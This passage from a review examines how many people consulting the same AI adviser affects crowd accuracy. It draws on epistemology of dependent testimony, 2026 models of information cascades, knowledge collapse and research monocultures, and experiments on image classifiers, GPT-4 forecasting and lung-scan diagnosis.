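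One of their examples shows how bad a crowd can be without any adviser. Each voter is right 99 per cent of the time on half the problems, which are easy, and 49 per cent of the time on the other half, which are slightly misleading. Individuals are therefore right 74 per cent of the time, but the majority vote of a very large crowd is right only half the time. If these voters copied the AI with probability 0.7, their majority vote would be right 90 per cent of the time. The misleading problems play the same role as the shared human bias did in the averages.

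Estlund (1994), in *Opinion Leaders, Independence, and Condorcet's Jury Theorem*, disputes the common assumption that following the same leader must destroy independence. In Estlund's example, a leader is right 80 per cent of the time, and two voters each agree with the leader 60 per cent of the time and are right 60 per cent of the time. Learning that one voter is right does not change the probability that the other is. More generally, Estlund argues that deference does not in itself violate independence if voters agree with the leader at least half the time and are right at least as often as they agree.

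To meet this standard, voters have to be good at choosing when to disagree. Suppose someone agrees with a newspaper's editorials on 70 per cent of issues, the newspaper is right 70 per cent of the time, and the reader disagrees at random. That reader is right only 58 per cent of the time, while the standard requires 70 per cent. The voters who copied the AI also fail to meet it. They agree with the AI 87 per cent of the time but are right only 81 per cent of the time, barely better than the 80 per cent they would get by rejecting its answers at random.

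Estlund's case proves that deference and independence are compatible, but it offers little comfort about large crowds. When the leader is wrong, the two voters are either both right or both wrong. When the leader is right, they tend to make their mistakes on different questions, and the two effects cancel. The negative correlation this requires, −0.28, is impossible among five or more voters if every pair is to have it. For people who consult an AI separately and then decide without coordinating, the covariance between two users' being right is

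a(1 − a)(p₁ − p₀)²

where a is the AI's accuracy, p₁ is a user's chance of being right when the AI is right, and p₀ is the same chance when the AI is wrong. This is zero for a fallible AI only if users do equally well in both cases. Anyone whose answers improve because they follow good advice, and suffer when they follow bad advice, fails that condition.

Dependence can also leave individual accuracy unchanged. Stickler, Ott and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of correlated information on pioneering decisions*, modelled ideal observers who collect evidence piece by piece until they are confident enough to decide. Each piece is either common to all of them or private, and they never communicate. A randomly chosen observer's accuracy does not depend on how much of the evidence is common. But the first to decide are up to 20 per cent less accurate than the rest, though equally confident. The others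 are often still undecided because their private evidence contradicts the common evidence. A majority vote among the early deciders improves accuracy only modestly, so a quick poll of people who draw on the same source could be unreliable even if each of them reasons perfectly.

### Does another person's agreement add evidence?

Philosophers have considered the problem for an outsider who cannot judge the question and can only see who agrees with whom. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Each follower is as reliable as the guru, but someone who already knows the guru's opinion learns nothing more about the question from a follower's.

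Goldman explains this with Bayes' rule. If X believes a claim, an observer should multiply the odds that it is true by how much likelier X is to believe it if it is true than if it is false. Learning that Y agrees then multiplies the odds by

P(Y agrees, given that X believes it and it is true) / P(Y agrees, given that X believes it and it is false)

For a blind follower both probabilities are 1, so the odds don't change. Y's opinion also adds nothing if Y follows X only 80 or 40 per cent of the time, as long as Y is equally likely to follow X whether X is right or wrong. The voters in the copying example raise the odds slightly because they sometimes use their own judgment. They agree with the AI 88 per cent of the time when it is right and 82 per cent when it is wrong, so each one multiplies the odds by 1.07, compared with 1.5 for the same person voting alone.

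But many users check the AI's reasoning for faults instead of copying its answer, and accept the answer only if they find none. Goldman allows for this case: if Y hears X's reasons, considers objections that X missed and still agrees, Y's agreement is additional evidence, because Y might have caught a mistake.

If an AI is right on 90 per cent of yes-or-no questions, and each user who checks its reasoning accepts all its right answers and rejects 40 per cent of its wrong ones, each user is right 94 per cent of the time. When both answers are equally likely at the outset, the AI's answer alone gives odds of 9 to 1 that it is right, and one user's acceptance raises them to 15 to 1. If users catch mistakes independently of one another, ten acceptances raise the odds to about 1,500 to 1. But users may all miss the same 60 per cent of the AI's mistakes, because the arguments for them are persuasive,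 and all catch the other 40 per cent. Each user then catches as many mistakes as before and is still right 94 per cent of the time, but the odds stay at 15 to 1 however many users accept the answer.

So Goldman's condition can hold for the first person who checks and fail for everyone after that. His account of novices suggests where this is likely. He distinguishes statements that outsiders can verify from "esoteric" ones that only specialists can, and adds that outsiders also struggle to judge whether the evidence supports the conclusion. Lay users who check an argument about a drug may well all catch an arithmetic slip and all miss a false premise about how the liver breaks the drug down. They may then judge the argument by how well it is put, though Goldman warns that a quick, smooth reply is an unreliable sign of expertise.

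Even independent checking may do little for a majority vote, because the majority overturns a mistake only if more than half the users catch it. In the example, 60 per cent of users still accept the AI's answer when it is wrong, so a majority of 101 users is right only about 90 per cent of the time, compared with 94 per cent for each user. The mistakes that users catch do reduce the size of the majority, from unanimous when the AI is right to about 60 to 40 when it is wrong, but the margin doesn't affect the result of a simple vote.

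Jennifer Lackey's 2013 chapter *Disagreement and Belief Dependence* challenges the view that a fully dependent opinion adds nothing. *Belief Dependence* (Barnett 2019) illustrates the dispute with a logic exam on which Anna gives one answer, Beth gives another, and Chad copies Beth's. For Lackey, Chad's agreement counts for something if he double-checked Beth's answer, or at least satisfied himself that she was reliable. If he merely parroted her, it counts for nothing, but Lackey attributes this to Chad's irrationality and sees no need for a separate rule about dependence. Lackey's view seems to favour counting careful chatbot users separately.

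Barnett replies with a case in which everyone is rational. Millions of people tell a chick's sex from its strut, and one person uses its head movements instead. Both rules are right 90 per cent of the time, and nobody ever misapplies them. If the millions say that a chick is male and the one says that it is female, an outsider should consider the two equally likely, even if the millions have never met and each discovered the rule alone. Barnett concludes that an opinion adds no evidence if someone who knew the other opinions could have predicted it with certainty. Chad's double-checking counts only if it might have changed his answer. His high opinion of Beth is a reason to trust her, but it would be just as good a reason if he had missed the exam.

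Barnett's account seems to fit AI users better. If a million people have tested a chatbot on earlier questions, their experience may be good evidence that it is reliable. Once an observer has accounted for this and knows the chatbot's latest answer, the users' agreement is further evidence that the answer is right only to the extent that they would have rejected a wrong one.

An observer often can't tell whether people got their opinions from the same source. The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that we may then presume the opinions are independent and go by how many people hold each one. Goldman disagreed, because two people who work in the same field often take their views from the same third expert. Pollock's presumption is even harder to defend when most people have access to the same few AI models.

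### Convergence as learning

Agreement alone doesn't show that people's conclusions are dependent, since competent people often agree. If people converge because they have learned the same truth, it may seem unreasonable to call that a loss.

The objection also holds if the AI is accurate enough. When people move halfway toward its answer, the crowd's estimate improves as long as the AI's squared error is less than three times the crowd's. For the unbiased crowd of 100, the AI's typical miss would have to be below 1.7 units, which is a high standard when a typical person misses by 10. For the crowd with a squared bias of 9, it would only have to be below about 5.5. The case for convergence is therefore strongest where people share a misconception that the AI lacks, or where the AI rarely makes mistakes.

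Sometimes nobody will combine the answers. A farmer planning next year's planting is better off with a harvest estimate whose expected squared error is 31.25 rather than 100, and has no reason to care about the average of a hundred other farmers' estimates. The loss falls on whoever averages the estimates, counts the votes or cites the agreement as evidence.

Convergence doesn't have to make the crowd's average less accurate if people learn from each other. Suppose the 100 unbiased estimators share their estimates and all adopt the mean. Their spread falls to zero and each person's squared error falls from 100 to 1, while the crowd's stays at 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly says that sharing sources during deliberation can make people's judgments more alike, but that each judgment then rests on a wider range of sources. If all 100 adopted the AI's answer instead, their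 spread would also be zero, but the crowd's squared error would be 25 because their own estimates would no longer count.

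## Models of populations that keep consulting the same AI

The hundred estimators in the wheat example each asked the AI once, in private. Real users come back, see what other people have concluded, and write things that may end up in the training data of the next AI model. Four mathematical models published in 2026 include parts of this process. They show what could happen to a population under stated assumptions, but not how large the effect is, because the modellers chose most of the numbers themselves.

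### A label that everyone sees

Some social media platforms label a news story with an AI prediction to warn users that the story may be false. *One AI Signal, Many Human Judgments* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) models users who judge such a story one after another. Each user has a private impression of the story, which is right with probability q, and sees the same AI label, which is right with probability a. Each also sees the earlier users' verdicts, but not the impressions behind them. The users reason perfectly, starting from even odds that the story is true. They multiply or divide those odds by a/(1 − a) for the label, by q/(1 − q) for their own impression, and by a factor for what they can infer from the earlier verdicts.

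Suppose q is 0.7 and a is 0.85, and the AI wrongly labels a false story as true. The label alone gives odds of 17 to 3 that the story is true. Even if the first user's own impression is that the story is false, the odds only fall to 17 to 7, so the user still judges it true. The second user can work out that the first would have said "true" whatever their impression, and so learns nothing from the verdict. Every later user is in the same position, so everyone repeats the AI's mistake and no one's private impression ever enters the public record.

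Every user follows the AI whenever it is at least as accurate as one user's impression, a condition that Lu and colleagues call the Gateway. If the AI is less accurate than that, the first verdict reveals something about that user's own impression. One impression that agrees with the AI's answer is then enough to start a cascade, in which all later users follow the AI whatever their own impressions. Two disagreeing impressions in a row start a cascade in which later users all reject the AI's answer. If each impression has a 70 per cent chance of being right, the crowd settles on the right answer 89 per cent of the time when the AI is right and 62 per cent of the time when it is wrong. When the AI meets the Gateway condition, those figures are 100 and 0.

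A slightly better AI can therefore make the crowd worse. By these formulas, if the AI is right 69 per cent of the time, the crowd ends up right about 80 per cent of the time. If the AI improves to 71 per cent, the crowd drops to 71 per cent, because the users' own impressions no longer affect the result. Following the AI outright is better than treating it as weak evidence only if the AI is right more than about 84.5 per cent of the time.

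An outsider who assumes the verdicts are independent will also be far too confident. If ten people who are each right 70 per cent of the time independently reached the same verdict, the odds that it was right would be about 4,800 to 1. If all ten followed an AI that is right 85 per cent of the time, the correct odds are only 17 to 3. The users in the model avoid this mistake because they know that everyone saw the label. People who read one another's conclusions online seldom know whether the others consulted the same AI.

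Lu and colleagues compared the model with data from an earlier experiment, in which groups of 11 people judged news stories in turn. The AI was right on 75 per cent of the stories, while people's own impressions were right only about 51.5 per cent of the time. Perfect reasoners would have followed the AI every time, but these participants did not. When they formed an impression before seeing the AI's label, they gave the label about half as much weight as their impression, and as much as three or four verdicts from earlier participants. When they saw the label first, they gave it as much weight as about six earlier verdicts. Roughly a fifth of the participants gave the AI at least as much weight as their own impression, which is enough to start a cascade immediately.

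The average participant therefore kept some independence, but only by overrating a private impression that was little better than chance. This independence did little to protect the groups from the AI's errors. When the AI was wrong, groups that saw its label were right well under half the time, compared with about 54 per cent for groups that did not see it. The assumption that private impressions are independent is also doubtful, because some groups agreed on a verdict against the AI whether or not it was right.

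In simulations, the best remedy was to give each user a separate AI prediction instead of the same one. In a crowd of 60, some of whom trusted the AI too much and some too little, this raised the accuracy of the final verdict from 85 to 99 per cent with a strong AI and from 77 to 88 per cent with a weak one. But the simulated predictions had independent errors. Rerunning one model for each user would not produce independent errors if its answers share most of their errors, as Fortuna and Bertalanič found.

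### An AI trained on its users' beliefs

Nothing the users do in the cascade model changes the AI. Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, study an AI that learns from the people it advises. Everyone starts with one independent, unbiased estimate of some quantity, and no further evidence ever arrives. From then on, people and the AI keep adjusting to each other:

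new belief = (1 − w) × average of the beliefs the person listens to + w × AI's answer

new AI answer = r × old AI answer + (1 − r) × weighted average of everyone's beliefs

Here w is the weight on advice, and r is higher when the AI updates more slowly. The weights in the second line represent how much each group contributes to the training data.

This averaging eventually brings everyone to the same belief, with or without the AI, so the final spread of beliefs doesn't reveal whether the AI did any harm. Harm is measured by the distance between the final consensus and the plain average of all the original estimates, which is the best possible use of the evidence. Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues call this distance the learning gap.

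Suppose two-thirds of the population belong to a majority whose first estimates average 60, and the rest to a minority whose first estimates average 30. The best available answer is then 50. Any two people are five times as likely to be connected if they belong to the same group, so members of the majority have more connections, and their estimates count for more than their numbers justify. With w at 0.2 and r at 0.5, the model's formula gives these results:

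| | Final consensus | Learning gap |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 52.8 | 2.8 |
| AI with 20 per cent of training weight on the majority | 45.0 | 5.0 |
| AI with 67 per cent on the majority | 51.5 | 1.5 |
| AI with 90 per cent on the majority | 54.7 | 4.7 |

The AI narrows the gap when its training data roughly match the population, and widens it when either group dominates the data. For a majority of this size, the gap is certain to grow once the majority has more than 80 per cent of the training weight, and it grows further as the groups become more segregated. The effect of favouring the minority is less predictable. If people rely on the AI only a little, favouring the minority narrows the gap at moderate levels of segregation and widens it at low and high levels.

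No developer knows exactly how segregated its users are or how much each group relies on the AI, so Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues ask whether any choice of training weights would shrink the gap across a whole range of such conditions. A range of choices will if the AI updates slowly enough, but practically none will if it updates faster than a certain threshold. This is because a fast AI learns from beliefs that people's neighbours and the AI itself have already skewed, while a slow AI mostly repeats what it learned from the original, independent estimates. Fast updating isn't always harmful, though. In the example with 67 per cent of the weight on the majority, even an AI that kept almost nothing of its old answer would leave a gap of about 1.7, which is smaller than the gap without AI.

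The case for slow updating depends heavily on the model's assumption that no new evidence arrives, under which a slow-updating AI's answers never go out of date. In practice, an AI that was slow to learn about a new drug risk would mislead people.

Specialized AIs do better in the model than a general one. If each trains only on the group with first-hand knowledge of its topic, the gap shrinks on every topic. Replacing them with one AI that uses the same training weights for all topics makes learning worse on at least one. But this result depends heavily on the assumption that people who know nothing about a topic start with a belief of zero, which their neighbours average in as if it were an estimate. This gives an obvious advantage to an AI that ignores the uninformed.

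### Knowledge collapse

People who can get good advice may also stop finding things out for themselves. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, model how this could affect shared knowledge. Everyone in the model has to predict both a general fact that is the same for everyone, such as how a disease works, and a fact about their own situation, such as the condition of one patient. They gain nothing from knowing their situation without the general knowledge.

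People choose how much effort to put into learning and, all else equal, prefer less. Effort improves their estimate of their own situation and also adds a little to the general knowledge that later people inherit, but nobody gains personally from their own contribution to that knowledge. The AI advises each person only about their own situation, so the better its advice, the less reason people have to make an effort. Its mistakes about different people are independent, so unlike the shared advisers discussed so far, it spreads no common error, and all the harm comes from lost effort.

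The stock of general knowledge, X, is the precision of the public's best estimate, which means 1 divided by its variance. From one period to the next it changes as follows:

1 / next X = 1 / (X + contribution from this period's effort) + drift

The model includes drift because knowledge goes out of date as the world changes. Effort in turn depends on X, because learning about one's own situation is more useful with the general knowledge to make sense of it.

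Whether knowledge can collapse depends on how strongly effort responds to its reward. Suppose the stock of knowledge is already small and then halves. Drift then destroys only about a quarter as much knowledge per period, so a quarter of the effort is enough to maintain the stock. But the reward for effort also falls by about 29 per cent. If effort has an elasticity of 2, meaning that a 1 per cent fall in the reward reduces effort by about 2 per cent, effort drops by half and the stock recovers. At an elasticity of 6, effort drops to an eighth and the stock keeps shrinking. The threshold is an elasticity of 4, at which effort drops to exactly the quarter needed to maintain the stock.

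Below that line, a more accurate AI lowers the stock of knowledge, but the stock still settles above zero. Above the line, a society that starts with more knowledge than a tipping point settles at a high level, while one that starts with less drifts towards zero. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar call this end state "knowledge collapse", in which general knowledge has vanished and the AI's advice about individual situations is still accurate but useless. A more accurate AI raises the tipping point and lowers the high level. The two meet at a critical accuracy, beyond which knowledge collapses from any starting point.

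On both sides of the line, long-run welfare in the model rises with AI accuracy up to a point and then falls. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar therefore consider a regulator who adds noise to the AI's advice. The regulator first withholds the advice until knowledge has recovered, then caps its accuracy. Better sharing of what people discover also raises welfare, without reducing the AI's accuracy, and makes collapse less likely.

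Peterson used the phrase "knowledge collapse" before this model was published, in the title of a paper that, according to *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026), argues that reliance on AI narrows public knowledge. Knowledge collapse is easy to confuse with model collapse, in which AI models trained on the output of earlier models become less varied and less accurate. *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse* (2026) describes a social version of that problem, in which each person gains from using AI but the AI-written material they produce makes later models worse. Knowledge collapse in Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar's sense can happen even if the AI does not get worse.

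In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, the literary scholar Hollis Robbins objects that the model's people are all alike. They live for one period, have the same motives, and cut their effort together when the AI improves. Robbins points out that real populations include older experts whose main work is to preserve and pass on knowledge. Their effort doesn't depend on the reward that the AI takes away. Even a small group of them would keep adding to the stock of knowledge after everyone else had stopped, so it could never settle at zero.

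The objection is correct that knowledge would not fall to zero, and Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar prove something similar in an extension of their model where AI itself generates some new general knowledge. The lowest possible steady state is then above zero, but it still falls as the AI's personal advice becomes more accurate, so a society could be stuck with very little knowledge instead of none. How much the experts would help depends on how many there are and on whether AI leaves their effort unchanged.

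The same extension also matters for the assumption that only people produce general knowledge. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar accept that AI already produces it where a computer can check the results, as in games, algorithm search and formal proofs. In those fields, the basic version of the model is too pessimistic.

### Researchers with the same adviser

*Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science* (Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin, 2026) examines what happens when scientists searching for better methods all consult one AI. It uses the NK model, in which a project consists of N yes-or-no choices and the value of each choice depends on K of the others. A team can settle each choice separately if K is zero, but if K is large, improving one choice at a time can leave the team with a project that no single change would improve, even though better projects exist.

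A team developing a drug might have to choose only its dose and whether to make it a pill or an injection. A low-dose pill scores 5, a high-dose pill 3, a low-dose injection 4 and a high-dose injection 9. If the team starts with the low-dose pill, changing either choice alone makes the drug worse, so the team stops there and never discovers the high-dose injection. An AI that advises only on doses might then recommend the dose used by the most successful project, which is the high dose. That advice is useless to this team, because the high dose works only as an injection.

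Each simulated community has 100 researchers. Each researcher's project involves 20 choices, and the AI can advise on 10 of them. In each round, a researcher may copy the best project among their contacts, ask the AI, or try changing one choice within their expertise. They accept a change only if it improves their project. The uniform version of the AI always recommends the 10 relevant choices of whoever is currently doing best.

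Uniform advice helped only when the AI's ten choices were largely independent of the other ten and researchers consulted it in moderation. It helped most where researchers had little expertise of their own. When the two sets of choices depended more on each other, the advice made little difference at best, and heavy use left the community worse off than it would have been without AI. On average, uniform advice reduced the diversity of projects during the search by 25 per cent.

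Fazelpour and colleagues trace the damage to premature convergence and wasted time. In premature convergence, everyone adopts the best method found so far before anyone has found a better one. Communities of broadly skilled researchers often made faster progress with the AI at first but ended up behind communities without it. Time is wasted when a researcher asks for advice and has to reject it, which loses a round they could have spent exploring.

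When AI harms a community in this model, the harm is visible only by comparison with a community that had no AI and kept searching for longer. Researchers never accept a change for the worse, so their solutions steadily improve even in the communities that the AI harms. The final state doesn't reveal the harm either, because nearly every community ends up with a single shared solution, with or without AI.

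Fazelpour and colleagues also tested two remedies. One, randomized advice, passes on the choices of someone picked at random from the top tenth of researchers. It preserved the benefits even under heavy use, and did slightly better than personalized advice, when the two halves of the problem were independent. It failed when the halves depended on each other, because a random choice among good projects is no more likely to suit the researcher who asked.

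Personalized advice recommends the single change that would most improve the researcher's own project. It helped across a much wider range of problems, and at low rates of use the community stayed as diverse as it would have been without AI, or became slightly more diverse. In another test, the AI again passed on all ten choices from one colleague, but picked the colleague whose choices would work best in the researcher's own project. This worked much better than uniform advice, which suggests that fit matters more than the size of the recommended change. The gains were even larger when researchers focused their own exploration on choices the AI could not advise on.

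This AI, however, has unrealistically complete information about the researcher's project, including exactly how much each change would improve it. A version that sometimes recommended a random change did only slightly worse, but researchers in the model recognize bad advice at once and lose only one round. Real scientists may follow a bad recommendation for years. The model also leaves out the possibility that personalized advice reinforces what a person already believes, and Fazelpour and colleagues warn against reading their results as an endorsement of personalized advice.

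### Conflicts between the models, and what could be checked

In these models, better advice, or more use of it, does not always leave a population better off. In the cascade model, the crowd does worse once the AI becomes more accurate than its users. In the effort model, welfare peaks and then falls, and in the research simulations, moderate use gives better results than heavy use.

The models give opposite results for personalized advice, which protects the simulated research community but destroys shared knowledge in the effort model. This is because the research model holds fixed how hard people explore in rounds when they don't ask the AI, however good it is, while in the effort model people would put in less effort. If both mechanisms operate in reality, personalization could keep people's answers varied while reducing the work behind them.

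The models also differ on whether pooling knowledge widely helps. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar find that wider pooling always helps, in a model where the pool consists of fresh, independent discoveries. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* favours specialized AIs over a general one, in a model where the pool consists of beliefs that people have already copied from one another and from the AI. This suggests that the value of wide pooling depends on how much of what people write still reflects something they found out for themselves.

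Some of the assumptions could be checked on real users. Lu and colleagues have estimated the weight people give an AI label, though from only one experiment. In a simple follow-up, researchers could show people a tally of verdicts and tell only half of them that all the voters had seen the same label. If the two groups were equally confident, that would suggest people don't discount agreement that comes from a shared source.

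Kallel and El Louadi (2026) point out in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* that the effort model depends on an elasticity nobody has measured. They add that a single figure for everyone would hide differences between fields. An experiment could randomly vary the AI's accuracy and record how much work people still do themselves. It would also have to track how people use the time they save, because they could add to shared knowledge by solving harder problems and publishing the solutions.

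Field data are harder to interpret. Kallel and El Louadi cite a study by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, which found that questions on the programming site Stack Overflow fell by about a quarter, relative to comparable sites, in the six months after ChatGPT's release. This decline fits the model, since programmers who ask a chatbot leave no public answer for others. But the same reasoning may now be recorded in private chats and company wikis, where researchers can't count it.

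The simulations assume that people can tell whether a recommendation suits their own case. Experiments can test this directly by giving people personalized advice on questions with known answers.

None of the four models allows for people learning from an AI how to interpret evidence, as well as what to conclude. *Contagious Misinterpretations* (Rodríguez Farrés and Cerquides, 2026) studies this kind of learning among people who talk to one another, without any AI. In its example, people use hospital admissions to judge whether a vaccine works. Some expect an effective vaccine to keep almost every vaccinated person out of hospital, while others expect only a clear reduction in admissions. If the stricter expectation spreads, everyone may conclude that a working vaccine has failed, even though they would have reached the right conclusion if they had shared only their beliefs about whether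 it works. But if people start out with mistaken expectations, the spread of an accurate one can correct their shared error. A chatbot that explains to millions of people what a set of figures means could have either effect.

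## Experiments on questions with known answers

When researchers know the correct answers, they can score both individuals and the groups they form. In *Will Humans-in-the-Loop Become Borgs?*, Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2021) were the first to demonstrate directly that AI advice can raise individuals' scores while lowering their group's score. They used an analytical model, experiments with people, and a simulation of groups. The AI was an image classifier, not a chatbot.

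### Losing what the AI doesn't know

People who received the AI's advice became more accurate, and their choices converged. They also lost part of what Fügener and colleagues call "unique human knowledge", meaning what people know that the AI does not. In an image task, a person has this knowledge about any picture they label correctly and the AI labels incorrectly.

This loss can matter more to a group than to its members, as an invented example shows. Suppose 100 pictures each have two possible labels, and the AI is right about 80 of them. Suppose also that people make mistakes independently of one another on each picture, and that the pictures within each row of the table are equally hard.

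| Correct answers | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| One person, on the 80 pictures the AI gets right | 58 | 74 |
| One person, on the 20 pictures the AI gets wrong | 12 | 4 |
| One person, in total | 70 | 78 |
| Majority of 101 people, in total | nearly 100 | 80 |

With the AI, each person correctly labels 16 pictures they would otherwise have got wrong and mislabels 8 they would otherwise have got right, for a net gain of 8. The majority vote doesn't benefit from the 16, because it was already getting those pictures right, but it does worse on the AI's 20 problem pictures. Without the AI, 60 per cent of people label each of those 20 correctly, which is enough for a majority vote in a large group to get nearly all of them right. With the AI, only 20 per cent do, so the majority gets them all wrong.

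Fügener and colleagues used their experimental data to simulate groups and found that groups of people who had AI advice were far less effective than groups of people who had none. The title compares people who had the advice to the Borg, the cyborgs of *Star Trek*, who perform well but have no individuality. The groups were only simulated, so the few members who still knew better than the AI could vote but could not explain their votes to the others.

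The study also tested personalizing the AI's advice as a remedy. This worked well for both individuals and simulated groups, plausibly because the AI can withhold advice where a person knows more than it does. The simulated researchers in Fazelpour and colleagues' work also did better with personalized advice. In practice, though, the adviser needs a way to find out what each person knows.

### Six forecasts with GPT-4 Turbo

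A chatbot holds a different conversation with each user, whereas an image classifier gives everybody the same label for the same picture. In *AI-Augmented Predictions*, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024) tested whether a crowd of chatbot users also loses accuracy. In November 2023, they asked people recruited online to forecast six end-of-year figures, including an index of US transport shares, the number of commercial flights in operation, and the dollar's exchange rate against the rouble. The final sample was 991 people.

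The researchers randomly assigned people to one of three assistants. The careful assistant was GPT-4 Turbo, which was new then but is now several generations old. It was instructed to reason like a "superforecaster", a person with an exceptional forecasting record. The biased assistant was the same model, instructed to be overconfident and to neglect base rates (how often similar things have happened before). The control group had an older, weaker model, DaVinci-003, instructed not to forecast at all. People had to use their assistant at least once but could otherwise ignore it.

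Schoenegger and colleagues measured each person's error as the distance between forecast and outcome, scaled to make the questions comparable. They had predicted that the assistants would make the crowd less accurate, and tested this using median scores.

| Average error (lower is better) | Control | Careful assistant | Biased assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals, six questions | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
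| Crowd median, six questions | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Individuals, without question 3 | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| Crowd median, without question 3 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.28 |

On all six questions, both assistants reduced individual error by about a quarter, and neither reduced the crowd's accuracy. Schoenegger and colleagues concluded that their data showed no consistent harm to crowd accuracy, but they remained largely agnostic about the effect.

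The lower half of the table comes from an exploratory analysis that leaves out one question. In that analysis, the careful assistant helped both the individuals and the crowd. With the biased assistant, individual error fell by 29 per cent while the crowd's error nearly doubled.

The biased assistant's forecasts suggest how this could happen. When Schoenegger and colleagues asked it the six questions directly, its answers were all too high, by between 13 and 471 per cent. An assistant like this can help somebody who has no idea how many flights are in the air, since a blind guess may be wrong by a factor of a hundred. But it also pulls people who had a reasonable idea in the same wrong direction. Nearly nine-tenths of the individual improvement on the five questions came from two of them, the share index and the number of flights. On flights, the average error fell from 0.39 to 0.03, although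 the assistant's forecast was 46 per cent too high.

The omitted question was to forecast the Bitcoin network's computing power, known as its hash rate. The averages imply that this question accounts for roughly four-fifths of the crowd's total error in both the control group and the group with the careful assistant. Many participants seem to have confused the hash rate with the price of a bitcoin, which is a far smaller number. The median forecast among users of the biased assistant was roughly 100,000 times as high as in the other groups, and therefore closer to the truth. These users may have done better because they understood the question, or simply because they wrote down bigger numbers.

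That is a sensible reason to set the question aside, and leaving out any of the other five barely changed the overall pattern. But Schoenegger and colleagues decided to drop it only after seeing the data, and five questions are very few. Even if the biased assistant had made the crowd worse on all five, chance alone would move all five in the same direction one time in 16. The reported confidence intervals are narrow (0.27 to 0.31 for the biased assistant's crowd and 0.12 to 0.18 for the control group's) because many people took part, but they don't account for the small number of questions. The analysis is better evidence that the split can happen than that it usually does.

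It is also unclear what the crowd figures measure. The study first describes them as based on the median forecast in each group, but then says that it took medians of the "dependent variable", which elsewhere in the study is a person's error. The error of the median forecast can be very different from the median error. If three people forecast 90, 100 and 110 and the outcome is 100, the median forecast has no error, but the median of the three errors is 10. If the figures are medians of people's errors, the rise from 0.15 to 0.28 means that the typical user of the biased assistant did worse, and that average error fell only because fewer people made wild guesses. The rise would then not show whether averaging had stopped working. Reanalysing the raw forecasts could settle this, and could also show how much the spread of forecasts fell, which the study does not report.

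Another limitation is that the control group used a weak chatbot. This kept participants' effort similar across the groups, but it meant that nobody worked without AI. Schoenegger and colleagues acknowledge that they therefore cannot rule out that the assistants made people perform worse than they would have alone.

It is not clear why people improved. The careful assistant forecast much better than the biased one when asked directly, yet in the main analysis the two helped people about equally. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that discussing numbers and uncertainty with a capable model may itself help. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that the experiment does not isolate the mechanism. The mechanism matters for the crowd because a person who copies the assistant's number also copies its error, while a person who thinks harder after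 the conversation may keep an independent one.

### Medical students reading lung scans

The lung-cancer experiments of He and colleagues support the opposite conclusion from those of Fügener and colleagues, although both used an image classifier. The main experiment involved 336 medical students in China with no experience of diagnosing scans. They all attended a one-hour lecture and a 25-minute workshop on ten real cases, then diagnosed 30 scans, half of which showed cancer. The researchers randomly divided them into four groups of 84, which had the AI's help only in the workshop, only during the diagnoses, in both, or in neither.

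The AI was trained on the records of more than 40,000 patients. It outlined the suspicious spot on the scan, listed measurements such as its size and density, and gave a probability of cancer. The students then made the diagnosis themselves.

| When students had the AI | One student's accuracy | Accuracy of three students' majority | Dependence penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 68% | 70% | 0.06 |
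| Workshop only | 71% | 73% | 0.07 |
| Diagnosis only | 75% | 83% | 0.02 |
| Both | 81% | 89% | 0.02 |

Among students without AI, a majority vote of three was only two percentage points more accurate than a single student, because the students tended to misread the same scans. Among students who had the AI while diagnosing, voting added eight points. With AI in both phases, the majority was right 89 per cent of the time, compared with 83 per cent for the AI itself, so the voters cannot all have merely copied it.

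The shared-error index tells a similar story. It fell from 47.15 in the group that never had the AI to 21.24 in the group that always had it. Greater accuracy alone would have lowered it somewhat, and the published figures make it possible to estimate by how much. For a student who misreads a scan, the expected share of the other 83 who also misread it is approximately

q + r(1 − q)

where q is the group's error rate and r is the error correlation. Without AI, the index corresponds to 47.15 / 83, or 57 per cent of the other students, and the error rate is 32 per cent. That gives a correlation of about 0.36. With AI in both phases the same calculation gives 0.08. If the correlation had stayed at 0.36 while accuracy rose to 81 per cent, the index would have fallen only to about 40. So accuracy alone explains about a quarter of the drop. The estimate is rough, because the index averages over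 students and not over errors, but a correction for this is unlikely to reverse the conclusion.

The fall in the dependence penalty is even harder to attribute to greater accuracy. Three students who always make the same mistakes would lose 7.8 percentage points to dependence if they were each right 68 per cent of the time, and 9.5 points if they were each right 81 per cent of the time. Greater accuracy in this range should therefore have raised the penalty, but the penalty fell by two-thirds.

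Without AI, groups of three students saw cancer in 42 per cent of the healthy scans and missed it in 18 per cent of the cancerous ones, so the students shared a tendency to over-diagnose. With AI in both phases, those figures fell to 13 and 9 per cent. An adviser that doesn't share a crowd's bias can correct it in everyone at once, and the remaining errors are then more likely to be individual than shared.

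This works only if the AI doesn't replace the old shared errors with new ones, and the students' willingness to overrule it helped to prevent that. Students who had the AI in both phases disagreed with it 16 per cent of the time when it was right and 65 per cent of the time when it was wrong. Under the covariance formula for people who consult one AI separately, the resulting gap between their accuracy when the AI was right and when it was wrong produces an error correlation of only about 0.03. However, the 65 per cent figure comes from five scans. If the AI's mistakes on those scans were easy to see, or if it gave probabilities close to 50 per cent, the students may have seemed better at spotting its errors than they would be with other patients.

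The gains in overall accuracy also obscure a rise in missed cancers. Students who had the AI only while diagnosing raised far fewer false alarms, but groups of three missed 22 per cent of the cancers, compared with 18 per cent for students who never had it. A hospital could reasonably decide that the reduction in false alarms doesn't make up for the additional missed cancers.

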